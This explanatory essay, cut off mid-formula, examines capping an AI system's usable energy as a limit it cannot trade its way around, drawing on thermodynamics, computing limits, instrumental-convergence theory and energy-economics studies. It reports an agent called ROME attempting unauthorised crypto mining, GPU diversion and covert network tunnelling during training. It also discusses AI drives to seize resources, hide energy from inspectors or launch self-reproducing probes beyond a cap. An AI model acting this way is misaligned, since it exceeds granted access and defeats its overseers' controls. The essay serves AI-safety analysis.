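# Usable energy as a universal measure for capping an AI's resources

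## What usable energy is and what a cap on it would limit

One way to make a powerful AI system safer is to limit its resources, such as its money, computing time, data, and the machines it can operate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that a system that only has to carry out tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. He also sees two obstacles. More power of either sort helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek it. Limiting particular abilities is also hard, because a general system doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that a designer could build to different strengths.

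Counting an AI's dollars or processor hours doesn't require seeing inside the system. But a cap on one resource is subject to the conversion problem, which means an agent can get around the cap whenever it can trade something uncapped for that resource. An agent with plenty of computing time can sell it for money, and one with money can buy data. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in *rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) that autonomous systems would want other people's resources and would take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He also expected them to gather information by trading, spying, breaking in and building better sensors.

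Something of this kind has already happened in training. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (Axios, 2026) reports that a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba found an agent called ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency while the team was training it. Nobody had told it to, and its behaviour set off internal security alarms. Mining means running calculations for which a network pays in digital money, so it turns computing time into money. According to the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, the agent also diverted GPUs (the processors that train AI models) and opened covert network tunnels, though that summary is labelled as AI-generated and deserves less weight. The team's own paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a training system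 with a component for giving agents secure, sandboxed (sealed-off) environments to act in.

Axios reported an attempt, so ROME may have earned nothing. The attempt still matters for a cap because ROME was trying to turn computing time, which training has to supply, into money, which training did not need to supply. A cap on money that counted only the agent's allowance would not have covered this.

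The proposal is to cap an AI's usable energy and matter, because everything it could hold or do is physical and uses both. An agent with a fixed stock could trade freely among money, computing time and data, but it would still run out of the energy and matter that all of them require.

The idea of capping an AI's usable energy grows out of an older observation that some resources help with almost any goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which summarises arguments by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists these basic resources as time, space, matter and free energy, which an agent could process into extra hardware, backups or protection. "Free energy" is the physicists' name for usable energy, the part of a system's energy that can turn into work in given surroundings. The "free energy principle" in neuroscience is a different idea.

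### Energy, entropy and the second law

Energy takes many forms, such as motion, height, chemical bonds, electric charge and heat, and can change from one to another. It is measured in joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, and the kilowatt-hour (kWh) on an electricity bill is 3.6 million joules. The first law of thermodynamics holds that the total amount of energy never changes. When a server draws 1 kWh from the wall, nearly all of it leaves the machine as warm air, and counting joules before and after would show no consumption. The server has used up the energy's ability to do work, which means an ordered push, like turning a shaft or lifting a weight.

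Entropy tracks that loss. The more microscopic arrangements a system could be in while looking the same from outside, the higher its entropy. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. A warm room is at 300 K and boiling water at 373 K.) For many practical calculations, it is enough to know that a body that takes in heat Q at a constant temperature T gains entropy Q/T, and a body that gives up heat Q at T loses Q/T.

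The second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy of everything taking part in a process never falls. Suppose 1 kWh (3.6 million joules) of heat leaks from a large tank of water at 373 K into a room at 300 K. The tank loses 3.6 million / 373, or about 9,650 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the room gains 3.6 million / 300, or 12,000. The total rises by about 2,350 joules per kelvin, so the leak can happen. The reverse, in which the room cools slightly and the tank heats up with no other change anywhere, would lower the total by the same amount, and nobody has ever observed it.

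Seifert (2012), in *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines*, points out that classical thermodynamics ignores fluctuations. In something as small as a single molecular motor, an individual run can lower the total entropy, and the second law holds only for the average over many runs. The chance of such a run typically shrinks exponentially as the system grows, so an agent on ordinary hardware could not rely on them for usable energy.

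### How much of a joule is usable

Now put an engine between the tank and the room. It draws 1 kWh of heat at 373 K, turns some of it into work and rejects the rest into the room at 300 K. The tank loses 9,650 joules per kelvin of entropy, as before. Work carries no entropy, so the rejected heat has to bring at least 9,650 joules per kelvin into the room, or the total would fall. At 300 K that takes 300 × 9,650, or about 2.9 million joules, which is 0.8 kWh. At most 0.2 kWh remains as work. The general formula for heat Q drawn at temperature T, in surroundings at temperature T₀, is

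maximum work = Q × (1 − T₀/T),

and here it gives 1 − 300/373 ≈ 0.196 kWh.

A kilowatt-hour of electricity carries practically no entropy, so a good motor can turn nearly all of it into work, and a perfect one would turn all of it. Only part of the energy in heat can become work, so a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do five times as much work as a kilowatt-hour of heat at some temperatures. The difference is larger for cooler heat. Heat at 41 °C in surroundings at 25 °C yields at most about 5% of its energy as work.

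Engineers call this measure exergy: the most work obtainable as a system comes into balance with stated surroundings. Physicists more often use the Helmholtz free energy,

F = U − TS,

where U is the system's internal energy, S its entropy and T the temperature of the surroundings. For a system in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, the most work it can deliver in passing from one state to another is the drop in F. Only differences in F mean anything physically, because the zero point of U is a matter of choice. A cap on free energy therefore needs a reference state, and the natural one is equilibrium with the surroundings, the state from which no more work will come.

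Compressing a gas shows why the entropy term matters. When one mole of an ideal gas (6 × 10²³ molecules) is squeezed into half its volume at a steady 300 K, its internal energy stays the same, because the internal energy of an ideal gas depends only on temperature. But each molecule now has half as many places to be, so the entropy falls by k ln 2 per molecule and F rises by kT ln 2 per molecule, about 1,700 joules in all. The gas returns those 1,700 joules as work if it pushes a piston back slowly, but none of them if it rushes into an empty chamber. A meter that tracked only the energy inside the tank would read the same before and after the compression.

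Exergy differs from Helmholtz free energy mainly in that it also accounts for the pressure and chemical make-up of the surroundings. Both depend on the surroundings as well as the system, which matters more for a cap than this difference. The kilowatt-hour of heat at 373 K that yields 0.2 kWh of work in a room at 300 K could yield 0.28 kWh outdoors at 270 K, and would yield nothing in surroundings at 373 K. An agent that moved its hot tank somewhere colder would gain usable energy without receiving any energy. A cap in joules of usable energy therefore has to specify the surroundings as well as the number of joules.

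Unlike energy, usable energy runs out, because every process that creates entropy destroys some of it. The amount destroyed equals the temperature of the surroundings times the entropy created. For the leak from the tank to the room, that is 300 kelvin × 2,350 joules per kelvin, or about 0.7 million joules, the same 0.2 kWh that an ideal engine would have delivered. Losing usable energy in this way is called dissipating it, and this is what a computer does when it consumes power.

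### Why information enters the account

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. A memory cell has two distinguishable states, and erasing it means leaving it in the state "0" whichever state it was in before. If the cell was equally likely to hold either value, its entropy falls by k ln 2, just as it does for a gas molecule confined to half its original volume. By the second law, entropy must rise by at least as much somewhere else, and in ordinary machines it leaves as heat. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as a useful one. It brings an agent's memory and calculations within a budget in joules by setting a minimum energy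 for erasing a given number of bits. Laboratory experiments have since come close to this minimum.

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, and computation itself may avoid it. The online notebook *Physics of Computation and Information* (2001) contains the objection that a machine could just keep the bits it no longer needs. Bennett answers that, in principle, it can do better than that. Any deterministic computation that saves a copy of its input can run as a series of reversible steps, and this need not take much more time or memory. On suitable hardware, run slowly enough, the heat per step could then fall towards zero. He adds that almost all real data processing dissipates far more than Landauer's minimum. The limit therefore links information to energy but doesn't set a maximum amount of computation per joule.

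### What "conversion-proof" demands

A cap is conversion-proof if no exchange of uncapped resources can get around it. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) provides a framework that helps make this definition exact. It needs only a collection of resources and a list of permitted conversions between them. The resources could be chemicals and the conversions reactions, or the resources could be drawings and the conversions compass-and-straightedge constructions. Nobody can construct a circle and a square of equal area from a blank sheet with those tools, but someone who starts with such a pair can construct many figures that would otherwise be impossible. The pair is a resource because the permitted constructions cannot produce it.

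Within such a framework, a "monotone" is a number M assigned to each resource that no permitted conversion can raise. If A can become B, then M(A) is at least as large as M(B). A cap that conversions can't get around has to limit a monotone. Money is not a monotone if the agent may sell things, because a sale increases its money, and computing time is not one if the agent may rent a server. The second law of thermodynamics has the same one-way form, and physicists sometimes view monotones as its counterparts, according to *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* (2023).

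A cap also needs an additive measure, so that an agent gains nothing by splitting its holdings into many small stocks or by pooling them. *Resource theories with completely passive states and passive states as free states* (2024) treats additivity as what typically turns a monotone into a proper measure. Not all standard measures are additive. Coecke and colleagues cite one for asymmetry, a quantum resource, that grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies.

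Usable energy does well here, under stated conditions. In classical, large-scale thermodynamics the free energy is a monotone, as *The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* (2015) explains. Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2011), in *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium*, worked out a quantum version. They imagine an experimenter with complete control, who may carry out any operation that conserves total energy and may draw on an unlimited supply of heat at one fixed temperature. Even this experimenter cannot raise the free energy. It also sets the exchange rates. When there are very many copies to convert, one unit of A makes at most

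(F of A − F at equilibrium) / (F of B − F at equilibrium)

units of B. If A stands 100 joules above equilibrium and B stands 40 above, each A makes at most 2.5 B. The argument that nobody can beat a reversible rate goes back to Sadi Carnot, the nineteenth-century founder of the theory of engines. If someone could, they could convert A into B and back again, end up with more A than they began with, and repeat the trick without end.

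Coecke and colleagues call any single measure "a rather crude way" of describing which resources can become which, because different measures can rank two resources differently when neither converts into the other. This matters less for a cap, which needs only a guarantee that no permitted exchange lifts the agent above the limit. A single monotone, meaning a measure that no permitted exchange can increase, provides that guarantee. It gives much less information about what the agent could do while staying below the limit.

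Brandão and colleagues' result requires that every source and sink of energy and entropy be counted explicitly. It also allows free heat at only one temperature, since an engine can run between that heat and a body at any other temperature, which makes the body a resource. Under these conditions, converting one resource into another in a closed system at a fixed temperature cannot increase the total usable energy.

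The second law of thermodynamics prevents an agent from making usable energy out of nothing, but an agent is not a closed system and can get more from outside. It can buy electricity, collect sunlight with panels it controls, or get people to spend their own food and fuel doing what it asks. The second law therefore guarantees a limit on the agent's usable energy only to the extent that someone meters what crosses the boundary around the agent, and that boundary can be drawn in several places.

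### Four quantities an energy cap could limit

An energy cap is any rule that sets a maximum number of joules an AI system may hold, use or release. The joules it holds, uses and releases are not the same. For example, an agent's server might draw 1 kWh in an hour, while fans and lamps in the same room draw another 0.3 kWh. The room also contains a battery storing 5 kWh, which the agent controls but does not use. At the start of the hour, the agent sends one message that switches on a 2-kilowatt heater in another building, and the heater runs for the whole hour.

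- A cap on the electricity drawn by the agent's hardware counts the server's 1 kWh.
- A cap on usable energy held counts the 5 kWh in the battery.
- A cap on usable energy dissipated inside a boundary, with the boundary at the walls of the room, counts 1.3 kWh.
- A cap on energy whose release the agent causes counts the heater's 2 kWh, and on most readings the server's own 1 kWh as well.

Under a limit of 1.5 kWh, this agent stays within the caps on electricity drawn and energy dissipated in the room, but exceeds the caps on energy held and energy released.

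## The case for energy as the common measure

People who favour an energy cap start from the resources any AI system would need to act. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, named space, time, matter and free energy as the four physical resources that all computation and physical action require. On this view, money, data and hired help, which are not on the list, each either consist of those four or give their holder a claim on somebody else's share.

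### Why almost any goal calls for more resources

On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use extra money to buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though its goal includes neither computers nor money. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

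Omohundro also expected a capable system to follow a "resource balance principle", under which the last unit given to each part of the system adds equally to the system's goal. If one more joule would do more in the sensors than in the processors, the system moves joules to the sensors until the difference disappears. This favours a single cap on energy, because the system can still divide its joules as its task requires. Separate caps on processors, storage and money would give it a reason to get around whichever one it hit first by trading.

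The same reasoning suggests that an agent under an energy cap would try to get more done per joule and might hide some of its energy. Omohundro (2007) expected the pursuit of efficiency to lead to better algorithms, compressed data, reversible computation and simulations in place of physical events. He also foresaw "energy encryption for hiding resources", and inspectors could not measure a store they did not recognise as energy.

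*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a resource's value depends on what its holder can do with the available technology, so only an agent with mature technology could use the four basic resources to pursue almost any goal. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could lead such an agent to gather resources without end. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue unless using the resources had some drawback or it found a better use for its effort.

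Gathering more may not be worth the effort for agents without that technology, or for agents whose rivals have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom accepts both exceptions, and the first applies to every AI system today. An agent can freely convert energy into everything else only if it already has the equipment. An agent that acquired a tonne of coal, for example, would still need a power station and chips before it could use the coal to think.

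### A formal model of resource-seeking

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts these arguments in mathematical form. It models the world as separate regions, each in some state. An agent divides its resources among the regions, and the share it sends to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, leave them intact or bring in new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total.

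Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region h, meaning that it values h the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in h that may need some resources to start, but never loses any and gains new ones along the way. They compare this to making solar panels, which take energy to produce and later return it. They prove three theorems.

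- If the agent has a best strategy that leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch in h, then at least one best strategy takes resources from h. Taking them costs the agent nothing, and it has no reason to leave h alone.
- If the resources from h would also allow the agent to do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best strategy takes resources from h.
- The same holds for an agent that cares about h a little. Let u be the best total it can reach in the other regions without h's resources, and Δu the most that the state of h can matter to it. If the resources from h would bring the total elsewhere above u + Δu, every best strategy takes them.

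Their example, the Bit Universe, models energy use. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X. The digits represent order and the X represents disorder. The agent can burn a digit to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, much as usable energy is permanently lost under the second law of thermodynamics. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others.

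Suppose an agent cares about region g, which has four cells and starts as 0000, but not about region h, which has four cells and starts as 0110. If it stays out of h, it has to burn two cells of g to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four cells of h, it can change every cell of g and end with 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that whenever the regions outside h contain at least m zeros, every best strategy burns all of h or all but one of its cells. If the agent does care about h, it still burns or rewrites nearly all the 0s there.

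The effect of an energy cap in this example depends on what it limits. If the agent may use only two units in total, it can change at most two cells, however much it burns. If the cap limits only what the agent may hold at one time, even a limit of one unit makes no difference, because the agent can burn a cell in h, change a cell in g, and repeat this three more times. A cap on energy held would need a cap on energy used alongside it.

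The theorems give a reason to expect a capable agent to gather resources, but they do not single out energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly enough to include technology, meaning machines and techniques for turning some resources into others. Some actions require a particular technology, and no amount of energy can make up for lacking it. Energy is the only currency in the Bit Universe because Benson-Tilsen and Soares designed it that way.

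The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it can't predict when a more limited agent would start to gather resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar, narrow result. If an agent gains new options while its old ones keep their value and become no harder to pursue, the best outcome it can expect cannot get worse. But acquiring resources takes time and may provoke other people to respond, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit.

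Benson-Tilsen and Soares use energy figures to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space holds so much more energy than Earth. Each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. This energy would still be worth something even with plentiful energy elsewhere. Anyone claiming that an indifferent AI would leave it alone would have to show that collecting it uses up more than it yields.

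### The argument, premise by premise

Even if we have reason to expect agents to seek energy, we need a further argument to show that capping energy would limit everything else. That argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each step has its own critics.

1. Every resource has a physical form. Money is a record in a bank's computers, data is a pattern on a disk, and a skill is a set of numbers in an AI's memory or of connections in a brain. The objection is that the physical form says little about what the resource can do. A disk that stores the password to a power station takes no more energy to write than a disk of random digits.
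2. Every physical change costs usable energy. Anything that happens at a finite speed creates some entropy, and thermodynamics even puts a ceiling on how much a system can learn per joule. Critics reply that the cost can be extremely small and that engineers keep reducing it, so a cap that is tight today may be loose in ten years.
3. No process creates usable energy. This is the second law, and nobody in the debate disputes it. The dispute is about whose energy counts as the agent's.
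4. Therefore a cap on an agent's usable energy limits everything the agent can do. Economists object that the worth of a joule depends on the equipment and knowledge that go with it, so a count of joules is a poor guide to power. Others point out that a small action, such as striking a match or sending a persuasive message, can set off far more energy than the agent ever held.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. It also requires that the agent's own joules pay for everything it causes, and that a joule buys at most some fixed amount of each kind of effect. If both were true, the limit would be a simple multiplication:

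largest possible effect = energy cap × highest possible exchange rate.

For some effects, physics limits how much one joule can do. One joule can lift 1 kilogram by at most about 10 centimetres, or erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. No comparable figure exists for persuading a voter or guessing a password.

In a 2026 internet forum essay, one advocate bases a general account of safety on the same physics. The essay compares three current approaches to AI safety (reading a model's internal workings, training it to share human values, and restricting what it can do) to psychoanalysis, indoctrination and slavery, which the author thinks have worked on people only for a time at best. Societies have done better with laws and separated powers, but nobody designed these for digital systems. The author proposes energy as a limit that no system could get around, because it is finite,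 comes from outside the system, and must be delivered to a particular place through physical equipment. The author rejects computing power as the limit because designers can change how it works, and a network that charged more for operations with wider effects would lose out to one that didn't.

On this account, humans are safe mainly because no person or group can convert enough energy fast enough to destroy everything. Morality and institutions also help, but less. An AI becomes dangerous when its capacity to turn energy into action outgrows the physical constraints on doing so. The account leaves open whether anyone can state this gap precisely.

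The essay is right that nothing can replace energy completely. For any particular job, though, a better method can replace some of the energy, and an agent that controls solar panels has its own supply. The comparison with human beings is also incomplete, because people have long used far more energy than their bodies supply.

### Energy and the size of civilisations

Some historians and scientists treat energy as the measure of what societies can do. Smil, in *Energy and Civilization*, calls it "the only universal currency", because getting anything done requires converting it from one form to another. He describes human history as a search for larger and more concentrated supplies of energy, and for cheaper and more efficient ways of turning them into heat, light and motion.

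The American anthropologist Leslie White made this into a law in 1943. Other things being equal, he held, culture develops as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools put that energy to work more efficiently. By culture he meant human activity as a whole, so he was not ranking one people against another. The usual formula is

C = E × T,

where C is the degree of cultural development, E is the energy harnessed per head per year and T is the efficiency of the tools. *Xenology*, an introduction to the scientific study of extraterrestrial life, took up White's theory as a guide to civilisations other than our own.

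White's law supports an energy cap only in part. An energy cap limits E and leaves T free. An agent that made its methods ten times as efficient would get as much done as if its cap had been raised tenfold. White thought technology was the main force behind cultural change, so T is too large a part of his theory to treat as a correction.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev left efficiency out. In 1964 he sorted technological civilisations into three types by the power they use, and Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reproduces his figures, which are in ergs per second. Converted into watts (joules per second), they are:

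| Type | Kardashev's description | Power |
|---|---|---|
| I | close to the level on Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² watts |
| II | able to harness the output of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ watts |
| III | in possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts |

The first two types differ by a factor of 100 trillion. Because the steps are so large, writers have since added fractional types such as 2.5. Ćirković (2016) also thinks it natural to add a Type 0 for communities that have not yet developed technology.

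Kardashev used the scale to argue that a civilisation like ours in 1964 could not have broadcast large amounts of information across the galaxy in every direction, even with all its energy, while a much more advanced one could. An energy cap relies on limits like this, which no cleverness in writing the message would have removed. But a sender that knew where its listeners were would need far less energy, because a beam that covers a millionth of the sky reaches the listeners inside it just as strongly with a millionth of the power.

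Centauri Dreams points out that the Kardashev scale is ambiguous, because it could refer to the energy a civilisation actually harnesses from its star or to any comparable amount. Whoever sets a cap on an AI's energy must likewise decide whether it applies to energy from a particular source or to the same amount from any source.

Kardashev's figure is also relevant to the claim that human beings are safe because they convert little energy. His 4 × 10¹² watts, divided among the 3.3 billion people alive in 1964, comes to about 1,200 watts each, or twelve times the roughly 100 watts a human body runs on. People used most of this power through machines, and some controlled far more than the average.

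### The physical limits of computation

The strongest support for an energy cap on computing comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000), he worked out how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could run if only the laws of physics constrained it. Each step of a calculation has to take the machine from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to make such a change, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The machine can therefore perform at most

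2E/πħ

operations per second, which is about 6 × 10³³ per second for each joule it contains.

Lloyd calculated the highest possible speed by supposing that all the computer's mass was available as energy. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram equals 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. His "ultimate laptop" would work on about 10³¹ bits at about a billion kelvin. It would be about forty orders of magnitude faster than the computers of 2000, though Lloyd did not claim that anyone could build it.

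Unlike Landauer's limit, Lloyd's also applies to reversible computers. It depends on the energy present in the machine, whether or not any of it turns into waste heat, so even a perfectly reversible computer would need energy to run fast. Lloyd later used the same approach in *Computational capacity of the universe* to put an upper bound on all the computation that could have taken place since the universe began.

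Memory has a different limit, which depends on the number of degrees of freedom in the device (the independent ways its parts can vary). This is one reason to cap matter as well as usable energy.

### What a gigawatt-hour could and could not do

These limits make it possible to test a particular cap. Suppose an agent may use no more than one gigawatt-hour (GWh) in total, which is 3.6 × 10¹² joules. That is about as much energy as one person gets from food in 1,100 years or, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure, a little over a third of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of land in a day.

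The table compares the cap with the least energy that some very large tasks would need. The two computing tasks consist of trying every possible key to a code. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, to try. Their figures assume a machine that erases one bit per key, using the minimum energy that Landauer's principle allows at 300 K.

| Task | Least energy, in joules | Number of 1 GWh caps |
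|---|---|---|
| Raise a cubic kilometre of rock by one kilometre | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | about 7,000 |
| Try every 128-bit key | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ | about 270,000 |
| Take the Earth apart against its own gravity | 2.2 × 10³² | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Try every 256-bit key | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ | about 9 × 10⁴³ |

The agent could do none of these with its own energy. Under the cap it could raise, at most, a block of rock about 51 metres on each side by one kilometre. Better engineering would not raise that limit, because the minimum energy needed depends only on the rock's weight and the height. For tasks like these, the advocates' argument succeeds completely.

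A reversible computer could use less energy than the figures for the keys, but Lloyd's limit would still apply. The ultimate laptop would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every 256-bit key, or about 500 million times the age of the universe. It would also defeat the purpose of the cap, since its one kilogram of mass is equivalent to 25,000 GWh. A limit on joules that ignored the mass of the agent's hardware would not enforce Lloyd's bound.

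Better methods make a much larger difference. Grover's algorithm, a search procedure for quantum computers, would find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. At its maximum speed, the ultimate laptop could take that many steps in less than a trillionth of a second. The energy cap limits how many steps an agent can take, but a better method can reduce how many it needs.

The limit on engineering also depends on what the cap counts. Getting one kilogram of material away from Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, so one gigawatt-hour could send off at most 57 tonnes. That may be plenty for the plan Bostrom describes, in which a single self-reproducing probe leaves Earth and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. If the probe set up one square kilometre of solar panels at Earth's distance from the Sun, and they converted a fifth of the light into electricity,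 they would produce another gigawatt-hour every three hours and forty minutes. The agent would stay under its cap only if the cap did not count the probe's energy.

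## The economists' case against measuring everything in energy

If joules measured what every resource is worth, a cap in joules would also limit how much money, labour and equipment an agent could command. Scientists and engineers have tried several times to measure whole economies in energy. The economist Joan Martinez-Alier starts his history of these efforts with William Stanley Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865). Economists have disputed such efforts for much of the time since.

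### Energy in place of money

Frederick Soddy, the English chemist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on radioactivity and isotopes, turned to economics after the First World War. Trenn (1979), in *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*, quotes him as writing in 1918 that "the energy available for each individual man is his income". Soddy's central argument compared wealth with debt. Food, buildings and machines take usable energy to make, and they decay. A debt at 5% interest doubles about every fourteen years and grows 130-fold in a century, which no stock of wheat or coal can do. He concluded that claims on wealth would always grow faster than wealth unless the state kept the money supply in line with what people produced.

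The Technocracy movement, which flourished in North America in the early 1930s, wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. *Exergy for Resource Accounting*, a page by present-day advocates of a similar system, describes dividing the energy available for personal use equally among the population and issuing each person their share as energy credits. In a country with 10¹⁸ joules available for 10 million people, each would get 100 billion joules. A chair that took 500 million joules to make and deliver would use one two-hundredth of that allowance. The Technocrats' certificates were also to expire after a set period and be non-transferable, so people could not save or trade them.

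The American ecologist Howard Odum objected that these sums treat all joules alike. Odum (1991) described resources and products as the real wealth of an economy and measured them by "emergy", the amount of one kind of energy, usually sunlight, that nature and people have used up directly and indirectly to make something. He estimated that it takes roughly 40,000 joules of sunlight to make one joule of coal, and about four times as many to make one joule of electricity. He divided a country's yearly emergy by its national income to get a rate per dollar, which he used to put a dollar figure on things nobody pays for, such as rain.

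All three schemes are proposals for how people ought to value things. None of them shows that prices actually follow energy. One of Odum's students tested whether they do.

### Costanza's test

Robert Costanza's 1980 paper in *Science* used an input-output model of the United States economy, a table of what each industry buys from every other. Economists can use such a table to calculate an industry's "embodied energy", the fuel it burns plus the fuel that went into everything it bought. Suppose a bakery sells $100 of bread. It burns 1 million British thermal units (Btu, about 1,055 joules each) and buys $40 of flour, each dollar of which took 50,000 Btu to produce. Its bread embodies 3 million Btu, or 30,000 per dollar. If prices were proportional to embodied energy, every industry would have about the same number of Btu per dollar.

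Looking back on the study, Costanza, in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, reports almost no correlation between an industry's dollar output and the fuel it burned directly. Adding the fuel embodied in its purchases did not help much either. The picture changed when he also counted sunlight and the energy costs of labour and government. The correlation then had an R² between 0.85 and 0.98. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.)

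The ecologist Robert Herendeen had disputed this result, and he and Costanza then worked on it together. *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (Costanza and Herendeen, 1984) used data for 1963, 1967 and 1972 on 85 industries, and also treated households and government as industries. Households sell labour and buy consumer goods, and government sells its services and receives taxes. This time Costanza and Herendeen left out sunlight and counted only fossil fuels, hydroelectricity and nuclear power.

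They compared two ways of recording where energy enters the economy. When they assigned all of it to the industries that extract or supply fuel and power, R² across the 85 industries in 1972 was only 0.25. When they assigned it to the industries that consumed it, R² was 0.85, rising to 0.98 with households and government included. Those two are so much larger than the rest that they strongly influence the fitted line, so 0.85 is the better guide.

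Total energy use and total dollar value can correlate closely across industries even when energy per dollar varies widely, because bigger industries tend to use more of everything. In 1972 a dollar of real estate services embodied about 31,000 Btu, while a dollar of water transport embodied about 245,000, or eight times as much. In 1967 a dollar of paving materials embodied seventeen times as much energy as a dollar of real estate services. Across the industries, the standard deviation of energy per dollar was about 64% of the average in both years.

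### Disputes over Costanza's correlation

Critics objected to how Costanza treated households. Standard national accounts put households outside the production system, because what people consume is the purpose of production and not an input to it. Costanza counted a worker's bread and heating as inputs to whatever the worker makes. Costanza and Herendeen answer that neither boundary is correct for every purpose. For a snapshot of the total energy that production requires, they think it reasonable to count people as part of the system, since people have already chosen what to consume. For predictions, they leave the question open. Anyone capping an AI agent's energy has to make a similar choice about whose consumption to count toward the agent's cap.

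The economist David Huettner objected that the method double counts energy, because the fuel that baked a worker's bread is counted in the bread and again in the worker's product. Costanza replied in 1982, and the 1984 paper treats the matter as settled. He is right about the arithmetic. Once bread counts as an input to labour, it no longer counts as final output, so the energy embodied in the remaining final output equals the energy that entered the economy. But this requires an unusual definition of output, and output defined this way came to between 63% and 75% of the ordinary national product in the three years.

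Herendeen had made a more technical objection, that adding labour would even out the results whatever the truth about energy. A laundry that takes in $100, as the bakery does, but burns 1 million Btu and buys no materials uses 10,000 Btu per dollar, against the bakery's 30,000. If each pays $40 in wages, and each dollar of wages carries 70,000 Btu, about what Costanza and Herendeen found for households in 1972, then with everything else unchanged the bakery rises to 58,000 Btu per dollar and the laundry to 38,000. The bakery's energy use per dollar falls from three times the laundry's to about one and a half times.

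Costanza and Herendeen tested whether the correlation was an artefact by running the 1967 model with different patterns of labour costs. If it were, any large labour input should produce the correlation.

| How the model assigned labour to industries | R² | Spread of energy per dollar (standard deviation ÷ average) |
|---|---|---|
| No labour | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Wages actually paid | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| In proportion to value added | 0.83 | 0.65 |
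| In proportion to total inputs | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Reverse of the actual pattern | 0.01 | 1.22 |

An industry's value added is what its output sells for, less the materials and services it buys. The correlation nearly vanishes when the wage pattern is reversed, so a large labour input alone does not create it. Herendeen accepted this and signed the paper.

The test does not fix another problem, which is that the tables record labour in dollars, so the model assigns energy to it in proportion to wages. If a surgeon earns ten times as much per hour as a cleaner, the model assigns ten times as much energy to an hour of the surgeon's work, whether or not the surgeon uses that much. The energy figures therefore already partly reflect the prices they are compared with. The remaining agreement between energy and price also has a specific source. Herendeen had proved that energy per dollar is equal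 everywhere only if each industry's direct energy use is proportional to its income from property, meaning profits, rent and interest. In the American data the two were fairly well correlated, perhaps because industries with a lot of machinery tend both to earn such income and to burn fuel.

Costanza and Herendeen claim only that embodied energy tracks the value of large groups of goods. They compare this relationship to the gas laws, which describe large numbers of molecules but predict little about any one of them, and they warn that it may fail for individual transactions. An AI agent trying to get around a cap could choose the individual transactions that yield the most value per joule.

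Costanza has since narrowed his interpretation. He now says the study measured energy cost, which tends to correlate with price in well-behaved markets, and that neither energy nor national income captures everything that contributes to human well-being. Odum disliked the result because he thought money left out so much that the correlation could not exist.

### Scarcity, matter and choice

Huettner had already given a simple reason to expect that prices and energy would come apart. In a competitive market, the price of a good has to cover every scarce input:

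price = (energy × its price) + (hours of work × the wage) + (machine time × its rent) + …

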